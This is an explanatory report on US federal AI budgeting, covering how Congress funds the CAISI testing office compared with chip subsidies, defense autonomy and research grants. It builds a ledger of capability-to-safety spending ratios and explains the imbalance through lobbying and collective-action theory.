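# Why legislatures fund AI capability more than AI safety

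## How legislatures decide AI spending, and what counts as capability or safety

For fiscal year 2026, the United States Congress allotted up to $10 million to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests frontier (most capable) AI models for dangerous abilities. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Department of Commerce. The office opened as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed CAISI in 2025. By November 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

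Congress has given far more money to hardware. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided more than $52 billion for the semiconductor industry, which makes the processors that AI companies use to train their models. Spread over five years, that is about a thousand times CAISI's allotment, though the comparison is rough because many chips go into cars and phones.

A legislature may divide its money this way partly because of what legislators want and partly because of its procedure, which treats a small new testing office quite differently from a factory subsidy.

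### From request to spending plan

Federal money starts as a request from the executive branch. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a briefing by two NIST officials to the agency's advisers, describes the process. NIST sends its request to the Department of Commerce, which adjusts it to fit the department's and the administration's priorities. The White House budget office then adjusts it again to fit the administration's priorities, and the president sends a budget to Congress. A safety program therefore has to pass two rounds of review before any legislator sees it. The request comes with detailed justifications, which the Senate Appropriations Committee calls its "primary tool" for evaluating what agencies ask for (*Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026*, 2025).

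Congress can ignore the request, and for 2026 it largely did. NIST's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requested $831.9 million, a cut of about $628 million, but Congress provided $1.847 billion. Gates and Szakal's slides show that $663 million of that total is earmarks, money that legislators direct to named local projects. Funding for NIST's own laboratory research still fell by about $13 million from the year before.

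An authorization is a law that creates a program and may set a spending ceiling, but provides no money. In February 2026, four senators introduced a bill to authorize CAISI, the Future of AI Innovation Act, which MeriTalk, a government technology outlet, described as a renewed effort to write the center into law. In June the House Science Committee had its own text, which would give the Commerce secretary 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation". A statute of this kind would make the office harder to abolish but would not fund it. Congress can also fund an office without an authorization, as it did when it gave CAISI its 2026 money before any statute had established the center.

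The money comes from an appropriation, a law that lets an agency enter into commitments, up to a stated sum, that the Treasury must later pay. *The Appropriations Process* calls this permission budget authority. Congress is supposed to pass twelve appropriations bills every year before October 1, when the fiscal year begins. CAISI is funded through the bill for Commerce, Justice and science, which also covers the FBI, the federal prisons, NASA and the weather satellites. The president signed the 2026 version on January 23, 2026, nearly four months late. *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (James, 2026) puts its total at $82.6 billion. The House had passed it in a package with two other bills, by 397 votes to 28, so a member's vote doesn't show what they think of AI testing.

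The paragraph of the act that funds NIST's research doesn't mention CAISI either. It provides a single sum of $1,249,239,000 (*Congressional Record*, 2026). CAISI's share appears in report language, the committee text in which appropriators set out how an agency should divide its money. According to *FY26 Appropriations*, an analysis by the budget newsletter Federal Budget IQ, NIST is to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement science, of which "up to" $10 million is for expanding its AI work through CAISI. On a plain reading, the $55 million is a minimum but the $10 million is a maximum, so NIST could spend well under $10 million on the center and still comply.

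Earmarks in the same account are better protected because the act itself reserves $405,331,366 for the listed projects and forbids NIST to transfer the money to any other purpose. Courts generally do not treat report language as law, though an agency that disregards it must face the same committees the following year. Under the rules the Senate Appropriations Committee describes, an agency must also give appropriators 30 days' notice before shifting more than $500,000 or 5 percent of a program's funds, whichever is less.

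When the regular spending bills are late, as they normally are, Congress passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies near last year's funding and usually bars new programs. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Budget Process Timeline* (2022) describes a common pattern in which a first stopgap runs to November or December and the final bills follow between December and May. Fiscal 2027 fits this pattern so far. The House cleared a stopgap on September 1, 2026, in time to avoid a shutdown (Roll Call, *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat*, 2026), and that measure expires on December 11. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Appropriations Committee, expected another one lasting "until sometime in February or March" (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026).

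A freeze like this does little harm to a large program that already has its money, but it is awkward for a $10 million office whose subject changes every few months, because the office keeps receiving roughly what appropriators thought suitable the previous January. Congress can write exceptions, known as anomalies, into a stopgap. Trapnell lists additions from the White House for the next stopgap, including extra defense funds, the Golden Dome missile shield and wildfire suppression.

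The last step is the agency's spending plan, due 45 days after the president signs the bill. This step gets little attention and probably deserves more, because the plan turns "up to $10 million" into an actual figure. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained in 2025 that the Commerce Department, NASA and the National Science Foundation had "failed to provide substantive spending plans" for that year. The 2026 deadline was March 9, but on March 27, nearly halfway through the fiscal year, Gates and Szakal still showed NIST's plan under review in the executive branch.

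### Money outside the annual bill

Everything so far concerns discretionary spending, which Congress has to renew each year. Much public money doesn't need annual renewal. Mandatory spending is set by a standing law and continues until Congress changes it. Tax expenditures are revenue the government gives up through exemptions or credits; they work like spending but rarely face an annual vote. According to *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank, some tax and spending laws are permanent unless Congress changes them, and others run for several years.

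Reconciliation is the fast procedure for changing such laws. Congress uses it to bring existing revenue and direct (mandatory) spending laws into line with its budget resolution, the yearly plan that sets overall totals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process*. A reconciliation bill can pass the Senate by simple majority, whereas the minority can block an ordinary appropriations bill by filibuster. For fiscal 2027, the president proposed putting $350 billion of new national security money through reconciliation, Federal Budget IQ's *FY27 Appropriations* reported in June 2026. That route was uncertain, since Congress had adopted no budget resolution for the year and two senior Republican senators doubted that there would be another reconciliation bill.

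Capability programs rely heavily on funding outside the annual appropriations process. The 2022 chip law itself provided several years of subsidies and created a tax credit for building chip factories, which a reconciliation law raised from 25 to 35 percent in 2025. Many states exempt data center equipment from sales tax. The 2022 law also gave NIST AI duties, including testbeds for "robust and trustworthy" systems and technical standards for safe ones, but it only authorized that work, leaving the funding to later appropriations.

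A yearly vote matters mostly because it determines who benefits when Congress does nothing, which is common. If legislators deadlock, a tax credit with years left to run keeps paying out, while an annual program freezes or shuts down. Supporters of the annual program have to compete with the FBI and NASA for funding every year, while supporters of the credit need to win only once.

Some capability spending, however, is just as exposed to the yearly vote as CAISI. Much academic AI research depends on the National Science Foundation, which is funded through annual appropriations in the same bill, and James reports that the administration's 2027 request would cut the foundation by 54.7 percent. Procedure therefore doesn't always favor capability over safety, but the biggest hardware subsidies have had a way around the yearly vote, and federal AI testing has not.

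### Sorting a budget line

Capability spending is public money, including tax relief, that makes AI systems more powerful, cheaper or more widely used. It covers chips, data centers, computing, AI research and AI that governments buy. Safety spending is public money for research, testing and standards meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. A narrow count includes only work on catastrophic risk, such as AI that helps someone build a biological weapon or that escapes human control. A broad count also includes work on fraud, discrimination or unreliable medical software.

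These definitions can overlap because one depends on what the money does and the other on what somebody meant it to do, so a single grant can meet both. The most workable rule is to classify each budget line by the task its funding text sets, and to report the line as mixed when the text sets both a capability task and a safety task. The name of the office receiving the money doesn't help classify it, and can change (CAISI has had three names).

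Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model between a question and its answer, can serve both safety and capability. A safety researcher can use it to locate the internal pattern that accompanies a deliberately false answer. An engineer can use the same method to find out why a model keeps getting a calculation wrong, and then sell a better model. A grant for detecting deception counts as safety, and belongs in the narrow count if the concern is loss of control. A grant for "understanding AI systems" with no further purpose is mixed, and counting it as safety would overstate safety spending.

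Testing models for cyberattack skill is harder to classify as capability or safety. A tester gives the model a practice network and records how far it gets. A developer can use the result to add safeguards before release, but a military that wants such a model can use it too. CAISI does this general kind of work. NIST says the center has voluntary agreements with frontier developers to test their models for "priority national security capabilities" and leads evaluations of American and adversary systems. Tests that inform safeguards or release decisions count as safety. Ranking a foreign rival's models is closer to competitive intelligence, and training a model to attack better is clearly capability work. One budget line can cover all of this, so even CAISI's $10 million is an upper bound on what it spends on safety testing.

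Shared academic computing is the easiest of these to misclassify. The 2026 bill put $30 million, three times CAISI's maximum, into the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and students access to computing power and datasets. The money buys computing for AI research in general, so it counts as capability spending, except for any share that the program's managers reserve for safety projects. Allies of safety researchers tend to welcome the program because those at universities badly need computing. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that campaigns for AI safeguards, praised the bill for "expanding the pool of researchers able to drive AI innovation", which is a fair description of capability spending.

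NIST's AI funding for 2026 includes $10 million of safety spending if one counts only CAISI, or $55 million if one also counts every other measurement project. Advocates on either side can choose the figure that supports their case.

### Why prevention is a public good

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else and nobody can keep non-payers from benefiting. A lower risk of AI catastrophe is a public good. If federal testers catch a model that would have helped someone make a pathogen, they protect the taxpayers who funded the program, including those who opposed it, and people in other countries who never heard of it. Because people benefit whether or not they pay, each person, company and country does best by letting others pay, so too little gets done unless a government collects the money.

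The benefit is also so diffuse that few people have reason to organize for it. CAISI's allotment costs each American about three cents a year, too little for anyone to hire a lobbyist over. A chip subsidy is a concentrated benefit, large enough for a few recipients that each has reason to lobby for it.

Public goods theory explains why markets undersupply protection, but not why a legislature would, since legislatures exist partly to correct that failure. National defense is the textbook public good, and Federal Budget IQ puts current US national security spending at $1.058 trillion. But defense has contractors, bases and a visible enemy, and AI safety has little of any of these. The benefit of testing is also not wholly diffuse, since OpenAI itself has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money.

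There are four proposed explanations for the imbalance, and more than one may be true. Companies that profit from capability spending are organized and lobby for it, while safety research has few backers with as much at stake. Chip plants and data centers bring jobs and construction to particular districts, where legislators can take credit for them. Sponsors can cite competition with China and national security to present capability spending as defense, which few members want to oppose. Legislators also have little political incentive to fund prevention, because voters seldom reward anyone for averting a disaster.

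## Counting what is spent on capability and on safety

All four explanations assume a large imbalance, but the federal government does not publish a figure for it. Agencies report their spending on AI research, but those figures exclude chip subsidies and most weapons and do not list safety separately. Anyone who wants the ratio of capability spending to safety spending has to calculate it from budget documents. For fiscal 2026, it ranges from about 8 to 1 to more than 2,000 to 1, depending on how the two categories are defined, so a ratio is of little use without those definitions.

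### Why no official series exists

The closest thing to an official series comes from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program, which coordinates computing research across federal agencies. Its latest annual supplement, NITRD (2026), puts the president's 2026 request for AI research at $2.8 billion. The series began with the 2020 budget, after an executive order required a standard way of accounting for AI research. NITRD notes that a 2020 law also requires consistent reporting.

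The categories follow fields of computing. Money whose main purpose is AI goes in a core AI column, and AI work inside robotics, data management or cybersecurity goes in a second table. Much safety research would fall under one of the core column's six focus areas, "security and resilience of AI systems", which covers research on making systems interpretable, controllable and steerable as well as defenses against hackers. NITRD gives no dollar figure for any focus area, and the government has never published a total for this one.

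The figures also arrive late. NITRD published the 2026 supplement in May 2026, a year after the request it describes and four months after Congress had enacted something different. Earlier totals covered only nondefense agencies, but the new one includes the military. The request therefore appears to fall 15 percent, from $3.3 billion for 2025 to $2.8 billion for 2026. Without the military, the 2026 request is about $2.2 billion, a cut of 34 percent. The tables show no figure for the National Security Agency or the intelligence agencies' research arm, though both take part in the program.

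People who want more capability spending complain about the same gaps. In SCSP (2024), the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on competition with China, blamed "the absence of standardized, timely, and accurate reporting" and said that stopgap funding laws make tracking even harder. It counted more than 200 federal AI research programs. It argued that Washington spends far too little on AI, comparing the official total, then about $3 billion, with a national commission's target of $32 billion.

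The Department of Energy now uses the term "Super Intelligence (SI)" in announcements about its AI programs, so searching budget documents for "artificial intelligence" will miss spending that the same search would have found a year ago.

### A procedure for the ledger

1. Choose one fiscal year and one stage: requested, enacted or spent.
2. List every account that could hold AI money, including standing laws and tax credits as well as the annual bills.
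3. Sort each item by the task its funding text sets: capability, safety or mixed.
4. Give both safety totals, narrow and broad.
5. Put multi-year money on an annual footing. Either divide each award by its length or count all of it in the year Congress provided it, and treat every line the same way.
6. Check whether two documents describe the same money under different names, and count it once.

Enacted amounts are usually the right figures for judging a legislature, because they show what legislators decided. Spending records also reflect what agencies did afterward. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported that House members asked the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about nearly $1 billion in held-up National Science Foundation (NSF) grants. Congress had voted for that money, so judging it by spending records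 would mean blaming it for another branch's delay.

Congress labels very little of the spending it enacts as AI, so for most research agencies the only 2026 figures are requests. The ledger below includes these figures and marks them as requests. They probably understate capability spending, because Congress rejected most of the requested cuts to science. NITRD's 2025 estimate of $4.2 billion is likely closer to what agencies had for AI research in 2026 than the $2.8 billion request.

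### Civilian research accounts

NIST's AI funding is the easiest to count. Congress set a minimum of $55 million for the agency's AI work, and the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, gives the enacted amount as $56 million. The 2027 request is $73 million.

CAISI accounts for almost all of that increase. The 2026 report language allowed it up to $10 million, though Gates and Szakal start from $11 million. They show its funding rising to $28 million in 2027, while the committee's figure is $27 million. The difference seems to be $947,000 of routine adjustments that the NIST slides list under CAISI. The administration made this request while proposing to cut NIST as a whole by more than half.

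Some of the new CAISI money is hard to classify as safety spending. About $11 million would pay for evaluating the capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security threats of American and foreign systems. Another $5 million would pay for publishing evaluations of frontier models and "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". Under the sorting rule, the $5 million counts as mixed. That leaves about $22 million of the 2027 request as safety spending, though this figure includes the ranking of foreign rivals.

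NSF's AI spending is harder to count because the published totals differ. In its 2026 request, NSF put AI at $655.2 million and warned that the figure may overlap with other topics. NITRD's tables list $516.7 million for the same request. *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026), from AAU, an association of research universities, says NSF spends $700 million a year on AI researchers and infrastructure. NITRD's estimate for 2025 was $890 million. The ledger uses $517 million, the lowest of these, because NITRD at least applies one set of categories to every agency. NSF's total presumably includes the $30 million for the shared computing resource, so adding it separately would count it twice.

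NITRD lists $531 million of requested AI research at the Energy Department for 2026, including $82 million at the agency that maintains nuclear weapons. The remaining civilian agencies add about $1.1 billion, most of it at the National Institutes of Health. Much of that is medical research that uses AI. It still counts as capability spending because it spreads the use of AI, but a large part of the official total is therefore health research rather than work on building stronger models.

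### What the Genesis Mission's $5 billion contains

The largest AI figure in civilian science is for the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. It connects the Energy Department's supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data with AI systems, with the goal of doubling the productivity of American research within a decade. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (July 2026) described "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments" from more than 15 agencies. The announcement does not divide the sum by agency or year, and it lists datasets and research facilities among the contributions, as well as awards.

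Kratsios told the House committee that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, Kovac reported, in a year when overall federal research funding was set to fall. By his account, the money would be redirected, and Congress did not appropriate $5 billion for Genesis.

Skinner (2026), writing for a nonprofit that follows state and federal science funding, collected the agencies' individual announcements:

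- NSF announced $400 million over four years for automated laboratories, $83 million for data centers that serve researchers, and a $100 million competition with proposals due in November 2026.
- The Department of War, the Defense Department's current secondary name, expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027.
- The National Institutes of Health described its research goals without giving an amount.

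Skinner also wrote that 278 Energy Department awards would share up to $5 billion. Skinner seems to have confused this with the government-wide total, since MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* puts the funding for that round at $293 million. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists the largest project at $60 million over three years and adds that selection "is not a commitment by DOE to issue an award". A $5 billion total would make the average award about $18 million, while $293 million makes it about $1 million, which is much more plausible given that universities lead 168 of the projects.

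With the Energy round counted at $293 million, the announced items total roughly $2.4 billion, less than half of the headline figure. More than half of that is defense money for fiscal 2027, which Congress had not yet provided. If the four-year NSF award is counted at $100 million a year, at most about $680 million belongs to fiscal 2026. The other $2.6 billion of the headline figure may include health research, earlier awards or the value of existing facilities, but no public document shows which.

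The Energy Department announced $320 million of Genesis-related investments in December 2025. FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* (2026) reported that the department was launching much of the program with its ordinary 2026 appropriations. For 2027, the administration sought $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office to run the mission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026), the administration planned to transfer the $1.2 billion from unspent balances of the 2021 infrastructure law, but the House Appropriations Committee left the transfer out of its bill.

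The clearest new money for this work is much smaller and came from the 2025 reconciliation law. The House committee's paper lists $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI systems and $115 million to use AI to speed up nuclear security work. Some of the $150 million probably paid for the investments announced in December, so adding together the law, the December announcement and the $5 billion could count the same dollars three times.

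The 2026 ledger does not list Genesis separately because the agency totals already include most of what it spent that year, and the rest is either planned spending or a sum that nobody has itemized.

### Defense

NITRD lists $636 million for defense AI research in the 2026 request, including $242 million at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's office for high-risk technology. The total covers laboratories, not purchases of drones or software. No public document gives an enacted total for all defense AI in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported one purchase-side figure, $225.9 million for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that tests drones and other autonomous systems.

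The definition of AI spending matters more for defense than for any other account. The Pentagon's 2026 request put "autonomy and autonomous systems" at $13.4 billion, a figure that includes whole aircraft and boats. An unmanned boat is mostly hull and engine, so counting its full price as AI spending would be a stretch, but leaving it out omits some of the most consequential AI that the government buys. The ledger leaves it out and therefore understates AI spending.

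For 2027, the administration requested $54.6 billion for the autonomous warfare group, about 240 times its 2026 funding. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists $53.6 billion for drones and defenses against them, which it describes as a "multi-year investment", and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. Comparing the multi-year $53.6 billion with CAISI's one-year budget would break the rule that amounts be compared on an annual basis.

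Most of this money also depends on a reconciliation bill that Congress has not passed. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) called this reliance "a bet". The Congressional Research Service (2026) confirms that the Department of War sought mandatory money for both drones and AI, and the department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion under "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy".

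That heading includes a new program to build the military's own AI computing, and two sources give very different figures for it. Defence Blog, a military news site, found $4.2 billion in the procurement volume, and nothing for the program in 2026. An unofficial dashboard, FedFM's *PB27 · Department of War · Inside Analysis*, gives $46 billion, out of $58.5 billion for defense AI overall. Both could be right if the rest of the program's money is in research or operating accounts. The larger figure is consistent with the heading's $102.5 billion total, since $46 billion plus the amount for the autonomous warfare group comes to just under that.

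### Chips and the reconciliation law

Congress funded the 2022 chip subsidies in yearly installments fixed in the law. The main chip fund received $24 billion for 2022 and $6.6 billion for 2026. The 2026 amount was split into $5 billion for factories and $1.6 billion for research. The 2026 installment is the right figure for a count of 2026 spending, because using the law's full $52 billion would compare five years of chip money with one year of spending on testing.

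No agency publishes how much of the chip funding supports AI, so the ratios below appear with and without it. The total excludes the federal tax credit for chip factories because its annual cost depends on how much companies build. It also excludes state tax exemptions for data centers.

The reconciliation law's money could be counted in fiscal 2025 or 2026. The president signed the law in July 2025, during fiscal 2025, and the Congressional Research Service records its nuclear security money as a 2025 appropriation available through 2029. The White House's 2027 budget adds the law's $151.5 billion for defense to the 2026 total. The defense title has its own AI items, such as $450 million for autonomy and AI in naval shipbuilding and $250 million for AI at Cyber Command. The ledger uses the stricter 2025 date and leaves all of this money out of 2026, though a count of money available that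 year could reasonably include it.

### What belongs in the safety column

The narrow count of safety spending includes only CAISI's funding, which is capped at $10 million, while the broad count starts with NIST's full $55 million. Both leave out safety projects inside larger programs, and the main places to look for those are NSF and DARPA.

NSF has explicitly funded safety research through its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program. The program, which the foundation Open Philanthropy helped fund, offered about $20 million over 2023 and 2024 for work on keeping machine-learning systems safe in conditions their designers did not foresee. NSF and NIST also support an institute for trustworthy AI in law and society with $20 million over five years, or $4 million a year. The institute belongs in the broad count because it mostly studies fairness and public trust. For comparison, NITRD listed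 a 2025 request of $72.3 million for the whole network of national AI institutes.

DARPA's programs are harder to classify as capability or safety. AI Quantified looks for mathematical guarantees about when an AI system will and won't perform as expected, which is safety research by most definitions. SABER builds teams that attack the AI in battlefield systems to find its weaknesses. It serves both purposes, because a weapon that resists tampering is less likely to hit the wrong target and is also a better weapon. NITRD's tables do not separate either program from the rest of DARPA's AI research.

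One way to handle the uncertainty is to overestimate safety spending deliberately. If all of DARPA's $242 million counts as safety spending and NSF still spends $14 million a year on the two efforts above, then adding NIST's $55 million brings the total to $311 million. The DARPA figure is certainly too high. The total may leave out smaller NSF grants, but it would take a great many of them to offset the excess.

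### The ledger and the ratios

| Budget line | Fiscal 2026 ($ millions) | 2027 request ($ millions) | Column |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI work | 55 (enacted minimum) | 73 | Broad safety |
| CAISI, within NIST | 10 (enacted maximum) | 27 | Narrow safety |
| NSF AI research | 517 (requested) | 655 (NSF's own count) | Capability, small safety share |
| Energy Department AI research | 531 (requested) | 1,200 for a new office, from older funds | Capability |
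| Defense AI research | 636 (requested) | No comparable figure; 58,500 for all defense AI (unofficial) | Capability, some mixed |
| Other civilian AI research | 1,085 (requested) | No comparable figure | Capability |
| **AI research subtotal** | **2,824** | | |
| Autonomous warfare group | 226 (enacted) | 54,600 | Capability |
| Chip fund installment | 6,600 (enacted in 2022) | None | Capability, partly AI |
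| **Total** | **9,650** | | |

Subtracting NIST's $55 million from these totals leaves $2.77 billion in capability spending on research alone, or $9.6 billion including drones and chips. Dividing these amounts by each safety count gives four ratios.

| Capability spending counted | Narrow safety count | Broad safety count |
|---|---|---|
| AI research only | 277 to 1 | 50 to 1 |
| Research, autonomous warfare group and chips | 960 to 1 | 174 to 1 |

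The generous count treats all of DARPA's AI work as safety, which lowers the research ratio to 8 to 1. Using NITRD's 2025 estimates instead of the 2026 requests raises the research ratio to about 410 to 1 on the narrow count and 75 to 1 on the broad one. If only a quarter of the chip money serves AI, the 960-to-1 ratio falls to about 460 to 1. Adding the Pentagon's $13.4 billion for autonomous systems raises the narrow ratio above 2,000 to 1.

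Capability gets far more money than safety under every one of these definitions, but the size of the gap depends largely on what one counts. The most defensible figure to give a budget committee is 50 to 1, because it compares research with research and counts all of NIST's AI work as safety. The most obvious correction, to the request figures, would make the ratio larger.

The ratio of capability to safety funding in the 2027 request also depends on which budgets are compared. CAISI's funding would grow to almost three times its 2026 maximum while NSF's AI request, by the foundation's own count, stays at $655 million, so the ratio of NSF's AI funding to CAISI's would fall from 66:1 to 24:1. But the unofficial figure of $58.5 billion for defense AI is more than 2,000 times CAISI's request. An advocate and an opponent could therefore both describe the 2027 budget accurately and give a committee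 opposite impressions of its direction.

### Ratios that measure something else

Several popular figures don't measure public spending. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, often repeats a gap of 2,000 to 1 between money for making AI more powerful and money for making it safe, and credits it to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The estimate covers the whole field, where company budgets far exceed all other spending, and there is no published list of what it counts in each category. It may well be about right for the industry, but Congress doesn't set company budgets, so the figure can't show how legislators choose.

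The career advice group 80,000 Hours estimated that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020, and billions on advancing AI. Much of the $50 million was philanthropy. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues wrote in *Science* in 2024 that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. That figure is a share of papers, though people sometimes repeat it as a share of funding. The two shares can differ because a paper on training a frontier model can cost thousands of times as much to produce as a paper on evaluating one.

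## Finding who gains from a spending line: the chip subsidies and the AI lobby

The first explanation for the imbalance is that an organized industry lobbies for capability spending. It draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest often fail to organize to pursue it.

Olson's reason was that people benefit whether or not they pay, which is also why public goods are underfunded. If a policy is worth V to a whole group, a campaign for it costs C, and one member gets a fraction F of the gain, that member will pay for the whole campaign only if F × V is greater than C. Suppose the policy is worth $1 billion and the campaign costs $2 million. If five companies share the gain equally, each gets $200 million, and any one of them would pay for the whole campaign. If 340 million people share it, each gets about $3. They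 could fund the campaign for less than a cent each, but each does better by leaving it to the others.

Olson allowed for exceptions. A large group can organize if it can make members pay, as some unions do, or if it also sells them something useful, as American farm organizations did with cheap insurance. One member's share of the benefit may also be large enough to justify paying for everybody. The last case matters for AI testing because a few developers may gain far more from testing than the average taxpayer does.

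The theory still predicts fewer public-interest groups than exist. The political scientist Jack Walker surveyed American interest groups for *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (1983) and found that most citizens' groups had started with money from foundations or other patrons. AI safety groups rely on such patrons too.

### What the incentive is worth

In a hypothetical example, a chipmaker is seeking a $5 billion federal award, and lobbying would raise its chance of success by one percentage point. The lobbying is therefore worth $50 million to the company (1 percent of $5 billion). A safety program would cut the country's expected losses from AI accidents by $1 billion, which is 20 times as much but only about $3 per US resident. A resident who could raise the program's chance of being funded by the same one percentage point would gain about three cents.

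The $50 million figure is somewhat high, because a company has to build a factory to collect the award and keeps only part of it as profit. The size of the award is realistic. By the end of 2024, the Commerce Department had awarded Intel about $7.9 billion, TSMC $6.6 billion, Micron $6.2 billion and Samsung $4.7 billion.

### Wilson's table

Olson's argument covers only the benefits of a policy. James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, added the costs in *Political Organizations* (1973) and later named the four resulting kinds of politics. The examples here are from AI policy.

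| | Costs fall on a few | Costs fall on many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics: copyright rules that set AI developers against record companies | Client politics: chip subsidies |
| **Benefits go to many** | Entrepreneurial politics: a law requiring developers to pass a safety test before release | Majoritarian politics: public money for safety research |

A budget line's place in the table depends on who receives the money, how much the largest recipients get, and who would notice the cost. Taxpayers as a whole pay for chip subsidies, which go to a small number of companies. Wilson expected such programs to pass fairly easily because the recipients push hard for them and nobody has much reason to oppose them.

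The benefits and costs of safety research are both widely spread, so funding it is what Wilson calls a majoritarian proposal. The table suggests that CAISI's program mainly lacks a sponsor, though people often blame a powerful industry for holding safety research back. No company would lose enough from CAISI's allotment to make lobbying against it worthwhile. In Wilson's account, majoritarian proposals pass when enough of the public cares about them and leaders accept that government should do the job.

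A program can move from one cell to another. If Congress let CAISI's testers block the release of a model, the burden would fall on a few developers, who would have good reason to resist. Budget limits can also shift costs. When appropriators have a fixed total for NIST, more money for CAISI means less for another laboratory, whose staff will notice the cut.

### The CHIPS and Science Act as a comparison

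The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 is a useful test because it appropriated the chip money but authorized most of the science money without appropriating it.

| Part of the act | How Congress provided for it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Grants for chip factories | Appropriated | $39 billion |
| Chip research | Appropriated | $11 billion |
| Defense, workforce and international chip funds | Appropriated | $2.7 billion |
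| 25 percent tax credit for chip factories | Tax law, with no annual vote | About $24 billion over ten years, as estimated in 2022 |
| National Science Foundation, 2023 to 2027 | Authorized only | $81 billion |
| Energy Department's Office of Science, 2023 to 2027 | Authorized only | $50 billion |

The chip companies, like the scientists, started with a program that had no money. Congress created the factory grants in a defense law in January 2021 but didn't fund them, and the industry spent the next year and a half seeking the money, led by its main trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association. In May 2021 chipmakers and large customers, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, formed a coalition that asked Congress for $50 billion. In June 2022 Intel postponed the groundbreaking ceremony for its Ohio factory and blamed the delay in Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and several free-market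 groups opposed the subsidies, but no rival industry did. The Senate passed the bill in July by 64 votes to 33.

The science agencies have done much worse. The act allowed NSF $62 billion over the four fiscal years from 2023 to 2026, and Congress provided about $37 billion. That shortfall of about $25 billion, or roughly 40 percent, has grown every year. For 2026, Congress appropriated $8.75 billion against a ceiling of $17.8 billion. The administration's 2027 request would cut NSF to about $4 billion, against a ceiling of $18.9 billion. The Energy Department's Office of Science came closer to its ceiling, at least at first, receiving $8.1 billion of the $8.9 billion allowed in 2023.

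Universities and scientific societies lobbied for the bill, as chipmakers did, and have asked for the promised money ever since. Olson's theory still fits in one respect. Four companies won about $25 billion of the $39 billion in factory grants, whereas NSF spreads its money over roughly 1,900 institutions, none of which would get more than a small part of any increase.

Procedure also explains part of the gap. Congress classed the chip money as emergency spending, which exempted it from the usual limits. The science money had to come from annual spending bills, and in 2023 a deal over the federal debt limit capped those bills for two years. The comparison can't separate the effect of the caps from that of the lobbying, but it shows that chipmakers obtained funding that later caps could not reduce, and that getting it took a long campaign.

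The industry then backed a bill to raise the factory tax credit from 25 to 35 percent and extend it for four years. The 2025 reconciliation law raised the rate but left out the extension, so a project still had to begin construction by the end of 2026 to qualify. On a $20 billion factory, the higher rate increases the credit from $5 billion to $7 billion. The extra $2 billion is about 200 times CAISI's maximum funding for 2026.

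In October 2025 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), urged the White House to work with Congress to extend the credit to AI data centers, AI servers and electric grid parts. Lehane put planned investment in Stargate, OpenAI's data center program with several partners, at over $400 billion in three years. If only a tenth of that qualified at 35 percent, the credit would be worth $14 billion.

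### What AI companies spend on lobbying

Companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. The table compares two quarters. Most of the earlier figures come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and most of the later ones from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). OpenAI's 2025 figure comes from the legislative tracking site Legis1, Amazon's 2026 figure from Quartz (2026), and Nvidia's from *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms*.

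| Company | July–September 2025 ($ millions) | April–June 2026 ($ millions) | Some subjects reported in 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.8 | 6.0 | Child safety, privacy, AI transparency, energy |
| Amazon | 4.4 | 4.4 | AI, taxes, satellites, telehealth |
| Google | 3.6 | 3.6 | Copyright, chips, AI workforce training |
| Microsoft | 2.0 | 2.7 | Tax, cloud computing, AI in education |
| Nvidia | 1.9 | 1.3 | Chip exports, energy, research |
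| Anthropic | 1.0 | 2.0 | Export controls, safety standards, defense purchasing |
| OpenAI | 0.9 | 1.2 | Copyright, computing infrastructure, cybersecurity |

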